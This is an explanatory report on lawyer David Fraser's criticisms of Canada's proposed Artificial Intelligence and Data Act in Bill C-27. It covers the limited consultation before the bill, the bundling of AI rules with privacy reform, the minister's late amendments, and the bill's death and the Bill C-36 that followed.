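# David Fraser on how Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was made

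## Fraser, Bill C-27 and the path of the bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, whose other two parts dealt with privacy. AIDA would have been the first Canadian statute of its kind. The law firm BLG (2022) noted at the time that no province or territory had tabled a bill on private-sector AI. AIDA never became law because Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

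David Fraser, a privacy and technology lawyer in Halifax, Nova Scotia, objected to several of AIDA's provisions and to how the government made the law. He criticized the government for holding little public consultation before introducing the bill and for putting the AI rules in the same bill as a privacy reform. He also criticized the minister for proposing large amendments after a parliamentary committee had begun studying the bill.

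### David Fraser

Fraser is a partner at the law firm McInnes Cooper. He earned his law degree at Dalhousie University in 1999 and joined the Nova Scotia bar in 2001. According to McInnes Cooper, he is a past president of the Canadian IT Law Association, once chaired the Canadian Bar Association's national section on privacy and access law, and teaches internet and technology law at Dalhousie. People outside the profession are more likely to know him for explaining the law on his Canadian Privacy Law Blog and his YouTube channel, which he also releases as a podcast, *Privacylawyer*.

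Fraser's clients are mostly businesses. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in October 2023 that he had practised privacy law for 22 years, mostly advising international companies on Canadian law (*Evidence*, 2023). These companies have typically built a privacy programme for Europe or California and want it to work in Canada too. He also advises Canadian firms, large and small, and acts in investigations by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the independent officer who oversees federal privacy law. In those investigations he has worked for both complainants and organisations facing complaints.

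Google is a regular client of Fraser's. He has represented the company before the Privacy Commissioner in various matters, including one over its Street View cars, which had picked up data from WiFi networks while photographing Canadian streets. Google also develops AI systems, so a Canadian law on private-sector AI would have concerned it directly. Fraser told the committee that he was appearing in a personal capacity and that his work for clients informed his opinions. His podcast carries a notice that the views in it are his own, not those of his firm or its clients.

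### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27 was formally called the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, drafted it, and the department's minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced it in the House of Commons. The bill would have enacted three statutes.

Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which has governed how businesses handle personal information since 2001. Under PIPEDA, the Privacy Commissioner works largely as an ombudsman who investigates and makes recommendations. The CPPA would have let the commissioner order a company to stop collecting or using data. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached 5% of a company's global revenue or $25 million,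 whichever was greater, according to ISED's *Bill C-27 summary*. Part 2 would have set up a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and rule on the penalties the commissioner recommended.

The government had already proposed a version of the CPPA and the same tribunal in an earlier privacy bill, Bill C-11, which it introduced in November 2020 and which died in 2021. That bill had no counterpart to AIDA, according to HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), a note from the Library of Parliament. Daniel Therrien, Privacy Commissioner from 2014 to 2022, later told MPs that he had considered Bill C-11 a step backwards, and that in Bill C-27 the government had adopted, at least in part, many of the changes he had asked for.

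AIDA, Part 3 of Bill C-27, would have applied to companies and others that design, develop, offer or run AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It did not cover federal government institutions. Its main duties concerned what it called high-impact systems. Whoever was responsible for one would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. IAB Canada (2022), the online advertising industry's trade body, also listed monitoring, record keeping, notice and rules on the use of anonymized data among the new obligations. According to the bill's summary, quoted by the law firm Lenczner Slaght, the minister could have ordered companies to produce records. An AI and Data Commissioner would have supported the minister in enforcing the Act, including through outside audits. The bill also created criminal offences for building AI with unlawfully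 obtained data, for reckless deployment that poses serious harm, and for deployment with fraudulent intent to cause substantial economic loss. The 2022 text did not define "high-impact", so a company could not have worked out from it whether its own systems would fall under the main duties. The bill left the definition, along with much of the detail of the duties, to regulations that the government would write after the Act had passed. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Canada's proposed AI law*, described AIDA as "more in the nature of an authorising framework".

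MPs and witnesses disagreed about how serious a defect this was. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of the committee, thought legislation should set out a policy framework, and summed up AIDA's approach as "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation." Therrien called Part 3 "skeletal" too, but he found the approach defensible for a young and quickly changing technology, provided the Act itself recognised fundamental rights, including privacy.

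### From tabling to prorogation

A Canadian government bill usually begins in the House of Commons, where a minister tables it at first reading without debate. At second reading, members debate the general idea of the bill and vote on whether to send it to a committee, a small group of MPs from several parties. The committee hears witnesses and then begins clause-by-clause review, in which its members vote on each clause and each proposed amendment. The bill then returns to the whole House for report stage and third reading, goes through similar steps in the Senate, and becomes law with royal assent.

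A government bill also dies if it has not passed when prorogation ends the session of Parliament, or when dissolution ends the Parliament itself ahead of an election. Such bills are said to "die on the Order Paper", the House's list of pending business. After a prorogation, the House can agree to revive a bill at the stage it had reached. Otherwise the government has to start again.

Bill C-27 went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) and never left committee. The dates up to May 2024 in the table below come from a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG.

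| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2022 | Champagne tables Bill C-27 |
| 4 November 2022 | Second reading begins |
| 24 April 2023 | The House votes at second reading and sends the bill to the INDU committee |
| 26 September 2023 | The INDU committee opens its study, and Champagne testifies |
| 24 October 2023 | Fraser testifies |
| 28 November 2023 | Champagne gives the committee the wording of his AIDA amendments |
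| 14 February 2024 | The committee finishes hearing witnesses |
| 8 April 2024 | Clause-by-clause review begins |
| 29 May 2024 | The committee pauses its study until September |
| January 2025 | Prorogation ends the session, and the bill dies |

Much of the delay came before the committee began its work. Ten months passed between tabling and the second-reading vote, and another five before the first hearing. Gowling WLG counted 31 meetings and 93 witnesses by the end of May 2024, including 20 witnesses from industry, 18 scholars and 17 lawyers. Clause-by-clause review was slow. In a little over seven weeks, the committee considered eleven amendments, eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the New Democrats. The committee still had to finish its work, and the bill then had to pass its remaining stages in the House and every stage in the Senate.

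### Where Fraser's views are on record

Fraser published his first post on the bill, *An overview of the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), with a video on 20 June 2022, four days after the tabling. The post mistakenly gives the tabling date as 26 June. Nearly all of it concerns the CPPA and the tribunal. Fraser mentions AIDA as the third of the new laws and leaves it for another episode.

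A week later, on 27 June, he followed with *Preparing for Canada's new Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2022), which is mostly practical advice for businesses. In it he wrote that he would not be surprised to see the bill pass largely in its current form before the end of the year. In fact, the bill had not even had its second-reading vote by then. He did hedge his forecast, calling the government "very unpredictable" and recalling that Bill C-11 had sat in the House without ever reaching a committee. He was more accurate about the order of the hearings, where he expected the minister first, then the Privacy Commissioner, then industry and advocacy groups. Champagne did open the study, and Commissioner Philippe Dufresne testified on 19 October 2023, five days before Fraser.

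Fraser's most formal statement on the bill was his testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) record that he appeared at meeting 91, on the afternoon of 24 October 2023. He shared the two-hour session with Therrien, BLG privacy lawyer Éloïse Gratton and two representatives of the Canadian Anonymization Network, a non-profit body of large data holders.

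Most of what he said there was about privacy law. He thought PIPEDA already worked "pretty well" and that Bill C-27 largely kept its principles while increasing the obligations. He argued that if Parliament wanted binding orders and heavy penalties, an independent body, either the Federal Court or the new tribunal, should decide when to impose them, because a commissioner who acts as advocate, investigator and judge has a potential conflict. He also asked for one national age at which a person stops being a minor, and for private lawsuits under the Act to go only to the Federal Court.

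Fraser discussed AIDA in a few sentences near the end of his five-minute opening statement. He said that it should be a bill of its own, and that leaving the government out of it was dangerous. He wanted Canada to recognise compliance with comparable foreign rules, so that a company already meeting European requirements would not have to start over. He also argued that the Act should exclude research and development entirely, because an AI system presents no real risk of harm until it reaches the public.

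He also thought that AIDA was open to a constitutional challenge, and Perkins asked him to explain why. Canada divides legislative powers between Parliament and the provinces, and the bill relied on federal authority over international and interprovincial trade. Fraser replied that Parliament has very little jurisdiction over a computer scientist doing research at the University of Toronto, or over a small company in Nova Scotia that adopts an AI system. In his view, saying in the bill that it applies to interprovincial activity would not give Parliament the jurisdiction it lacked.

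Fraser's testimony covers only one of his three complaints about process, the joining of AI and privacy law. He did not mention consultation before the bill or comment on the minister's amendments, although Therrien discussed the privacy amendments at length in the same session.

McInnes Cooper (2025) does make the complaint about consultation, in a clause near the top of an article published on 3 March 2025, two months after the bill died. The firm draws five lessons for a future AI law, which should fit with the laws of Canada's trading partners, apply to government, stay within federal jurisdiction, have a commissioner independent of the minister, and leave out basic research or treat it lightly. The firm names no author, but four of the five lessons match points that Fraser had made to the committee, and the sentence "The government has guns" appears in both the article and what he told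 the committee. He may well have written the article or contributed to it, but that is an inference from the overlap, so it is safer to credit the firm.

Fraser returned to the subject on 29 June 2026 in *Canada's proposed new privacy law*, a post about Bill C-36. The government had tabled that bill two weeks earlier in its third attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The bill has no part on AI, and Fraser remarked in passing that AIDA had been in the wrong bill.

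## Consultation before and after the bill was tabled

Fraser criticizes the lack of consultation in one sentence of an article he wrote with his colleague Sarah Anderson Dykema, which McInnes Cooper published in March 2025. They write that AIDA "wasn't preceded by any significant consultation with industry or civil society groups" and that many people considered this a serious issue. Their byline appears in a saved copy of the web page on Longterm Wiki's *McInnes Cooper Key Lessons*. They don't develop the point, and only one of the article's five lessons, a suggestion to draft jointly with the provinces, has much to do with how a government should prepare a bill. Fraser's October 2023 testimony doesn't address consultation.

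The word "significant" allows for some contact, so a single early meeting would not refute the complaint. A proposal for AI rules published before 16 June 2022, or a round of meetings about such rules before then, would refute it.

### What ISED did before June 2022

Mark Schaan, a senior assistant deputy minister at ISED, described the preparation to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 17 October 2023. The government had first consulted on its innovation and skills plan, which identified data and digital technology as an area for work. It then held an open consultation on that area, with privacy and trust as one of the themes. The responses led to the Digital Charter, a set of ten principles. After releasing the charter, the government consulted on specific proposals for modernizing PIPEDA, and the feedback informed Bill C-11 and later Bill C-27.

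The privacy part of the bill has a respectable history of consultation. But Schaan did not name any consultation on an AI statute, and Bill C-11 had no AI part for anyone to comment on. People who answered questions about PIPEDA may well have brought up automated decisions, but Schaan gave no sign that anyone had asked them whether Canada needed an AI commissioner or new criminal offences for AI developers.

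Even on privacy, MPs had trouble getting a direct answer. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, asked several times whether Schaan had met the Privacy Commissioner about the bill before ISED drafted it. Schaan spoke of ongoing engagement, and eventually said there had been engagement "in the lead-up to the tabling of Bill C-27". He did not say what the commissioner had recommended. A week later Perkins asked Therrien, the former commissioner, about the preparation of Bill C-11. Therrien recalled a couple of discussions with Champagne and his predecessor but, according to the committee's transcript, also said his office never saw the text.

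In the House, supporters of the bill pointed to much the same history. On 28 November 2022, one said that consultations on digital media and feedback on a consultation document had identified some of the issues AI raised, according to the parliamentary record republished by openparliament.ca (2022).

In March 2024, an MP asked about this gap in a written question, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2024). It requested the date, attendees and topic of every meeting with private stakeholders before 1 June 2022 that had helped inform the drafting of AIDA. The question is not evidence that any such meetings took place, though its wording presupposes them. ISED may have consulted companies or researchers privately, but if it did, Schaan did not mention it when he had the opportunity.

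### The companion document

ISED made its main attempt to explain AIDA nine months after the bill was tabled. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, ISED published a "companion document" on 13 March 2023, while the House was still debating the bill at second reading. The document set out the Act's aims and scope, gave examples of systems it might cover, and offered a timeline for the regulations. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Gowling WLG, was to "reassure actors in the AI ecosystem in Canada" that the government did not want to trap people acting in good faith or discourage innovation.

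An article on the legal news site JD Supra explains that the timeline put consultation on the regulations after royal assent. Departments routinely consult on regulations once they have a statute, but with AIDA this meant the public would help decide which systems the Act covered after Parliament had passed it. ISED defended the approach as agile.

Technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called the companion an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms of AIDA. He had met four ISED officials in January 2023, two months before the companion came out.

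### Who attended the 314 meetings

Champagne told the committee on 26 September 2023 that his office and department had held "more than 300 meetings with academics, businesses and members of civil society". House of Commons minutes show that Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, quoted the claim in a motion asking for the details. Généreux did not dispute the number, but he worried that the government seemed to have consulted none of the experts who had testified so far, according to openparliament.ca.

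He was wrong about that. The list Champagne (2023) sent in November has entries for Éloïse Gratton and the Canadian Anonymization Network. Both had appeared on the same panel as Fraser. The list has no entries for Fraser or McInnes Cooper, but it has five for his client Google.

The list covers 314 meetings held between 23 June 2022, a week after the bill was tabled, and 25 September 2023, the day before Champagne testified. Since all of them took place after the bill was introduced, they are not evidence against the complaint that ISED failed to consult beforehand. In his covering letter, Champagne drew attention to the outreach on AIDA "following its introduction, given the novelty of the legislation", though novelty would seem a better reason to consult before introducing a bill.

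The total is also a weaker measure of consultation on AI than it appears, because the meetings concerned the privacy parts of the bill as well. Eight entries are for privacy officials from Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta. Another six are round tables on a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, which Schaan described to MPs as a bridge until regulation was in place. It is hard to tell whether most of the others concerned AI, since the table lists the stakeholder, the date and the government attendees but not the topic. An MP asked for the topics in a written question in the House in September 2024, also on openparliament.ca. Officials and political staff handled nearly all the meetings. Champagne attended two, one with the government's AI Advisory Council and one with Shopify.

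Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who has studied the social effects of computing since the 1970s, sorted the entries by type. He presented his results to the committee on 31 January 2024, as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He counted 223 meetings with business organisations, including 36 with American technology giants, and nine with Canadian civil society organisations. That gives business about 71% of the meetings and civil society about 3%. ISED and the minister's office met Microsoft 15 times, not counting a round table, which is more than they met all Canadian civil society organisations combined.

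Clement told MPs that the list contained no organisations representing the people AIDA was meant to protect, including Indigenous peoples, consumers, immigrants, children and workers. He was mostly right, as the list includes no trade union or Indigenous organisation. But the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which represents consumers, has four entries, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission has two.

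### Meetings and public consultation

Critics had asked ISED for a formal consultation on AIDA, rather than meetings, well before Champagne produced his list. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) made that request in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* on 2 November 2022, two days before second reading began. They wanted the department to hear from community advocates and groups representing racialized, Indigenous, LGBTQ, disabled and poor Canadians, as well as researchers and lawyers.

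On 25 September 2023, 19 organisations and 26 individuals repeated the complaint in OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). They called the lack of "structured, deliberative, and wide-ranging consultations before and since tabling" anti-democratic. In their view, ISED should not have been the main or only drafter of a bill that affected human rights, labour and culture. They also thought the department had put more effort into consulting on the voluntary code than on the Act, and called the code a distraction. The Assembly of First Nations also raised consultation issues, which OpenMedia and other critics cited in a later set of recommendations.

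These checks on the government's account are not fully independent of each other. Clement and Christelle Tessono both signed the joint letter, and Clement also contributed to a report on the bill for the Centre for Digital Rights, another signatory. Several of the critics had also met the government. Champagne's list has three entries for Clement and seven for Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who signed the letter. Tessono met an ISED official in July 2022, before her report appeared. At least eight of the letter's 45 signatories are on the list.

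These contacts are consistent with Clement's complaint to MPs that there was no *public* consultation. In a public consultation, a department publishes its questions, anyone may answer, and outsiders can compare the answers with what the department does next. The meetings had none of these features. The public learned who had attended only because a committee demanded the list, 17 months after the bill was tabled.

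### What later meetings could change

Champagne replied in his letter that the meetings had helped to inform the changes he was proposing to both the CPPA and AIDA, and that those changes reflected a diversity of views.

A text does give people something definite to argue with. Schaan told MPs that technical experts had "dug in" on definitions, such as the one for de-identified information, which would be hard to do with a set of principles. But his examples were all about privacy, although Lapointe had asked what ISED had learned from the meetings on the bill as a whole. The CPPA was a detailed statute, and people had already criticized its predecessor closely. There was less to correct in AIDA because it left its central term undefined.

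Consultation before drafting can address questions that are very hard to reopen later. These include whether Canada needs an AI statute or could change existing laws instead, whether a statute should cover government as well as business, which department should write it, and whether the provinces should write part of it. ISED had settled all of these by June 2022. Officials could still take advice on the definition of a high-impact system, the division of duties between developers and users, and the commissioner's powers.

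Once the House has approved a bill at second reading, a committee cannot accept amendments that go beyond the bill's scope and principle. The House approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023. Before then, the government could have withdrawn the bill and introduced a better one with little procedural difficulty. About two thirds of the 314 meetings had already taken place by that date, so ISED had heard from most of its critics while it was still fairly easy to start again. Late consultation limited the government's options, but until April 2023 the government was also choosing to keep the existing bill.

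Clement told MPs that AIDA lacked democratic legitimacy and that the committee process could not supply it. He wanted the government to send the bill back for redrafting, and thought it could do so on the original timetable. He also gave the committee eight areas to fix if it went ahead anyway, so he evidently thought late changes were worth having.

### The professor and the provinces

Earlier consultation could have resolved only part of the constitutional objection, because the rest was not open to negotiation. Fraser had testified that Parliament had very little authority over a university researcher. In their 2025 article, he and Dykema argued that it had none over a computer science professor doing basic AI research, whatever the Act said about trade.

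A defender of AIDA could reply that the Act never covered the professor, because basic research isn't trade. That would protect the Act from this challenge, but it would also leave much of Canadian AI outside it. Fraser had warned in his testimony about "significant gaps" between what federal law could regulate and what the provinces already controlled.

The article's remedy is cooperation through the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, where federal, provincial and territorial representatives prepare model statutes for their legislatures to adopt. Ottawa and the provinces would pass compatible rules, with Ottawa covering the activities within its powers and the provinces covering the rest. Vass Bednar, who runs a public policy programme at McMaster University, suggested something looser when she testified alongside Clement. She said that provinces might want their own AI frameworks to resolve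 some of the ambiguities, and that Canada should welcome that.

Early talks could have shown whether the provinces wanted such a scheme and where each thought federal authority ended. Champagne's list gives little reason to think ISED asked them even after the bill was tabled. Apart from the eight meetings with privacy officials, the list has two entries for the Ontario government and one for British Columbia's. It omits Nova Scotia, where Fraser practises, and the Quebec government, although Quebec's innovation council appears twice.

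Fraser asked the committee to take research and development out of the bill, which an amendment could have done at any point before the bill passed. This was much easier than getting matching provincial statutes, which no amendment to a federal bill could have produced.

Even early consultation could not have settled whether AIDA was constitutionally valid. Provincial consent does not give Parliament a power that the constitution withholds, and only the courts can rule on the limits of Parliament's power. The article cites *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* as a warning, but that decision dates from October 2023, too late for anyone to have raised it with the drafters. They did have an earlier warning from 2011, when the Supreme Court found that a proposed federal securities law went beyond the trade power. A model statute from the Uniform Law Conference would have applied only where a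 legislature passed it. In a province that declined, the professor might have had no AI statute to comply with.

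## Putting AI rules in a privacy bill

In a single clause of his testimony, Fraser objected to combining AIDA with the privacy reform. He told MPs that AIDA "should be its own bill and subject to its own study" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 091*, 2023). He gave no reasons, and no one on the committee asked for them. In their 2025 article for McInnes Cooper, he and Dykema wrote that AIDA's inclusion in a bill mainly about privacy came as "a big surprise to many". The article's five lessons do not include keeping the two subjects apart.

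Fraser asked for AIDA to be put in a separate bill, so that it could pass or fail without affecting the privacy reform, and to be studied separately, so that it would have its own witnesses and hearing time.

### The privacy bill's head start

By the time Champagne tabled Bill C-27, people had been arguing over its privacy part for a year and a half. Bill C-11, the 2020 version, never reached a committee, but it gave lawyers and regulators a full text to criticize. Fraser, one of the critics, said in The Hill Times' *Data-protection bill needs to be on parliamentary agenda this session* (2021) that people had been clamouring for significant penalties, but Bill C-11 "didn't make anyone happy".

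The criticism had some effect, though slowly. As Privacy Commissioner, Therrien recommended that the law recognize privacy as a fundamental right, and he told MPs that the government had left this out of both Bill C-11 and Bill C-27. Champagne accepted the recommendation in September 2023, on the first day of the committee's study. The change had taken two bills and three years, and by then members of every party on the committee supported it.

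Critics of the CPPA could also borrow from existing laws. The Canadian Anonymization Network thought the bill's definition of "anonymize" set an impossible standard, because it required that no one could ever be identified from the data. The network set up a working group in August 2022, held a workshop with more than 100 participants, and proposed to the committee a short addition about reasonably foreseeable risk. It cited at least 12 statutes in support, including Quebec's and Ontario's.

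Critics of AIDA had no earlier version or provincial law to borrow from. The government had not yet defined a high-impact system, so witnesses who wanted a better definition had no existing one to work from.

### One committee and one timetable

The House of Commons sent all of Bill C-27 to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) in one order. According to the committee's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023), the chair expected about 13 meetings with four or five witnesses each when the study opened. Those meetings had to cover three proposed statutes. Perkins said the committee would deal with privacy first and return to AIDA later, and he asked Champagne to come back then.

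Dividing the work this way was sensible, but witnesses often had views on both subjects and only one chance to give them. Fraser had to cover both in his opening statement, which he ended by saying that he had a longer list. MPs then asked him only one question about AIDA.

House rules allow the Speaker to divide the vote on a government bill that combines unrelated matters. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce reminded the committee of the Speaker's 2022 ruling that members would vote on AIDA separately from Parts 1 and 2. An MP could therefore support the privacy reform and oppose the AI rules.

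The ruling left the bill whole, because the Speaker's power applies only to the votes at second and third reading. There is still a single debate at each stage and a single committee study between them. A committee can divide a bill only if the House instructs it to. Once both portions had passed second reading, they went to the same committee, which had to report them back to the House together.

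Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, told Barry Sookman on 28 November 2023 that members had tried to keep the subjects apart and had split the bill "for voting purposes", "but it's still one bill here", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He asked how well Sookman could have prepared for testimony on the full bill, and whether the committee would have to call back its original witnesses. Part of the problem was that MPs were still waiting for the wording of the minister's AIDA amendments, a delay that would have held up only AIDA if it had been a separate bill.

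Sookman replied that the government should take AIDA out of the bill, study it properly and introduce a new bill. The government expected to spend two years on regulations anyway, so he thought Canada would lose no time. That is optimistic, since the regulations would still have had to come after the new Act. A longer study could have saved time only by settling questions otherwise left to the regulations.

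At the same meeting, Généreux said the committee had known from the start that some parts of the bill needed separate treatment. The next questioner, Liberal Tony Van Bynen, asked Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, to compare AIDA with the European Union's AI Act. He then asked about a privacy enforcement matter, orders forcing companies to delete illegally collected data. Denham was well qualified to answer both questions. The exchange shows how the hearings drifted between AI and privacy, but also why a government might want to study the two together.

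### The minister's case for one bill

Champagne made that argument on 26 September 2023. He told the committee that AI, data and privacy were "kind of a whole" to him because they were so interconnected. He presented the bill as a way to put the principles of the Digital Charter into practice in both fields.

AI regulation and privacy law overlap. Many AI systems use personal information, and the CPPA had its own provisions on automated decisions. Champagne's usual examples of high-impact AI, systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job, raise questions of privacy as well as bias. He also planned to let the AI and Data Commissioner share information with the Privacy Commissioner. Drafting the two laws together would have made them easier to coordinate.

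Champagne's argument supports coordinating the two statutes, but he did not explain why that required a single bill. ISED could have drafted separate bills side by side, and Parliament could have passed the CPPA first and added the links to AIDA later.

He also argued that the matter was urgent because PIPEDA was older than Facebook and the iPhone, and ChatGPT had since shown how quickly AI was changing. Governments get a chance to update such laws perhaps once a decade, he said. That might be a good reason to put everything into one bill, but PIPEDA's age is also a reason to pass the CPPA quickly, and so not to attach it to something more contentious. In The Hill Times' *‘The devil’s in the details, and we don’t have any’*, Masse said that the privacy sections would be easier to fast-track, while the novelty of AI would hamper the study.

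### Who asked for a split

On 25 September 2023, the day before Champagne testified, civil liberties groups asked in a joint letter for AIDA to be handled separately from the rest of Bill C-27. They warned that "shoehorning" AI rules into the bill would leave too little time to study AIDA and take attention away from privacy. After hearing about the minister's amendments, Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, one of the signatories, still wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and reintroduce it separately.

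The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 200,000 businesses, made a similar request on 31 October. It wanted the CPPA to "move forward without delay", and worried that Canada's privacy law would fall out of step with the EU's while the provinces each wrote their own. It asked for more consultation on AIDA and suggested that the committee look at how the Speaker's ruling might let the privacy part go ahead. The ruling offered less help than the Chamber hoped, because although the House could have passed the CPPA and rejected AIDA at third reading, the committee would have had to deal with both first.

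The two groups' agreement on procedure is more persuasive because they wanted such different AI laws. The civil liberties organisations thought AIDA was too weak and wanted it to cover government and security agencies. The Chamber's members objected to its criminal penalties, which they feared would drive AI companies out of Canada. The Chamber also asked for 36 months to phase in both laws, which makes its call for speed on privacy a little less pressing.

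The requests continued after the hearings ended. On 24 April 2024, nearly 60 organisations, companies and academics wrote to Champagne asking him to separate AIDA from the bill and hold a full public consultation on it, according to The Hill Times' *Data privacy as a human right must be recognized*. They called the committee's study of AIDA "hasty, confusing and rushed". By then the committee had begun clause-by-clause review, and the government kept AIDA in the bill.

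### Did AIDA hold back privacy reform?

AIDA almost certainly delayed the privacy reform. The committee was still hearing AI witnesses at the end of January 2024, months after it had started on privacy. With only the CPPA and the tribunal to study, it could probably have begun clause-by-clause review before April.

AIDA is much harder to blame for the slow review that followed. On 8 April Brad Vis, a Conservative, proposed adding the fundamental right to privacy to the preamble, and the amendment passed two days later. After that the committee slowed down, and it had considered only eleven amendments when it paused at the end of May. Committees normally take clauses in order and AIDA was the last part of the bill, so members were still a long way from it.

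The privacy parts had caused plenty of disagreement on their own. At Fraser's hearing, Masse asked each witness about the proposed privacy tribunal, and their answers differed. Adam Kardash of the Anonymization Network was fully in favour, because fines could reach hundreds of millions of dollars and companies needed a fair process. Gratton worried that a tribunal would add risk for businesses and disrupt their informal dialogue with the commissioner. Therrien said no other jurisdiction he knew of had such a body, and expected it to duplicate the commissioner's work and make Canadians wait longer for a remedy. Fraser thought the Federal Court could do the job and that setting up a tribunal would delay the law by several years.

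Masse also told Champagne that he would not support a privacy tribunal that could order the Privacy Commissioner to pay costs. The Competition Tribunal had recently done this to the Competition Bureau after the bureau failed to block Rogers' takeover of Shaw, a rival telecoms company. MPs disagreed with the government about a clause allowing companies to use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", and witnesses pressed for the law to cover political parties. None of these disputes depended on AIDA. The number of amendments doesn't show which of them slowed the review, though the dispute over the tribunal is a likely candidate.

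The timetable before the hearings also suggests that AIDA was not the main reason the bill did not pass. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois told Champagne that his government had not been very proactive in bringing the bill forward in the House. Bill C-11, which had no AI rules attached, had also failed. Splitting the bill would have improved the CPPA's chances, but the committee had still not finished clause-by-clause review at prorogation, nine months after the review began, including the long summer break.

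### Bill C-36 and the 2026 AI strategy

The government's next privacy bill, Bill C-36, left AIDA out. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced it on 15 June 2026. The bill would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, recognize privacy as a fundamental right and create a new regulator, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Like the CPPA, it has provisions on automated decisions, and its top penalty is the same as the CPPA's, based on Gowling WLG's figures.

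Fraser called the bill "an entirely new framework" on his blog, but told readers who had followed earlier attempts that they would recognize a lot of it. He sees no principle of restraint in the legislation, according to National Magazine's *Is the feds' digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain*. The new regulator would be a commission, with one commissioner overseeing investigations and a division handling adjudication. This is a different answer to the question about independence that divided witnesses in 2023. Scassa told the magazine that renewable five-year terms would weaken the commissioners' independence.

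Even without AIDA, the privacy bill has not passed quickly so far. Its official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed no second-reading debate by late July, and the bill was still at second reading in late August. Parliament's summer break explains much of the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of how the bill will fare.

The government has also shown that related laws can proceed as separate bills. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June 2026 and would share a regulator with Bill C-36, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains. Bill C-34 went to the Canadian Heritage committee, which in November planned at least 16 hours of hearings. But a separate bill can still be vague. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticized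 the government for leaving dozens of key issues in Bill C-34 to future regulations. Critics had made a similar complaint about AIDA.

Ottawa does not appear to be planning a new AIDA. Its national strategy, *AI for All*, came out shortly before Bill C-36. DLA Piper reads the government's approach as dealing with AI risks through targeted laws, including privacy reform, rather than a standalone AI statute. Bill C-34, for example, would cover chatbots. Max Jarvie, a lawyer whose comments appear in a Mondaq notice, sees the remaining gap as a deliberate choice to keep Canada competitive.

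The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which signed the 2023 letter calling for AI rules to get their own bill, now complains in a statement on its website that Bill C-36 "offers scant constraints on AI". Keeping AI rules out of a privacy bill protects that bill from delays over AI, but it also lets a government proceed with privacy and never return to AI.

AI regulation has at least received the separate study that Fraser wanted. In 2026 the INDU committee studied the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries, this time without a bill to amend. Sookman (2026) published his testimony from that study in *AI Regulation in Canada*. In 2023 he had told the same committee to wait for a proper AI bill. He now prefers to adapt existing laws where possible and to leave regulation to bodies that already know each sector, with new AI rules only where there is a clear need.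 He said that even the prospect of a law like AIDA had prolonged contract negotiations, and sometimes stopped them, because the parties couldn't agree on who would bear the risk.

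## The minister's amendments during the committee study

Champagne opened the committee's study on 26 September 2023 by promising MPs that he would amend his own bill, though he had no legal wording for the amendments. Three of them concerned privacy and five concerned AIDA. The AIDA amendments would list classes of high-impact system, set separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, distinguish companies that develop AI from those that deploy it, strengthen the AI and Data Commissioner, and bring key definitions closer to the EU's.

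The AIDA wording came nine weeks later and replaced all the duties in sections 6 to 12, the core of the Act. By then Fraser and many other witnesses had testified. Fraser doesn't discuss the timing in his testimony or in his 2025 article with Dykema, so criticism of it comes mostly from MPs and Sookman.

### Nine weeks without a text

Perkins asked Champagne to table the amendments that day so that witnesses could discuss them. Champagne and the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, both understood that legal text normally comes at clause-by-clause review. The transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology shows that Masse was unhappy with this. The committee had asked witnesses to propose amendments, and now they would have to guess which of their concerns the minister had already dealt with. Masse joked that he could have ChatGPT draft the amendments from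 Champagne's remarks. He also worried that a well-meant promise could fail as law, and recalled an earlier bill with amendments "that nobody quite understood the consequences of".

Two days later, Privacy Commissioner Dufresne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that he was delighted the government now agreed to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. According to openparliament.ca, Vis then moved to order Champagne and ISED to produce the amendments and any briefing notes and memos about them.

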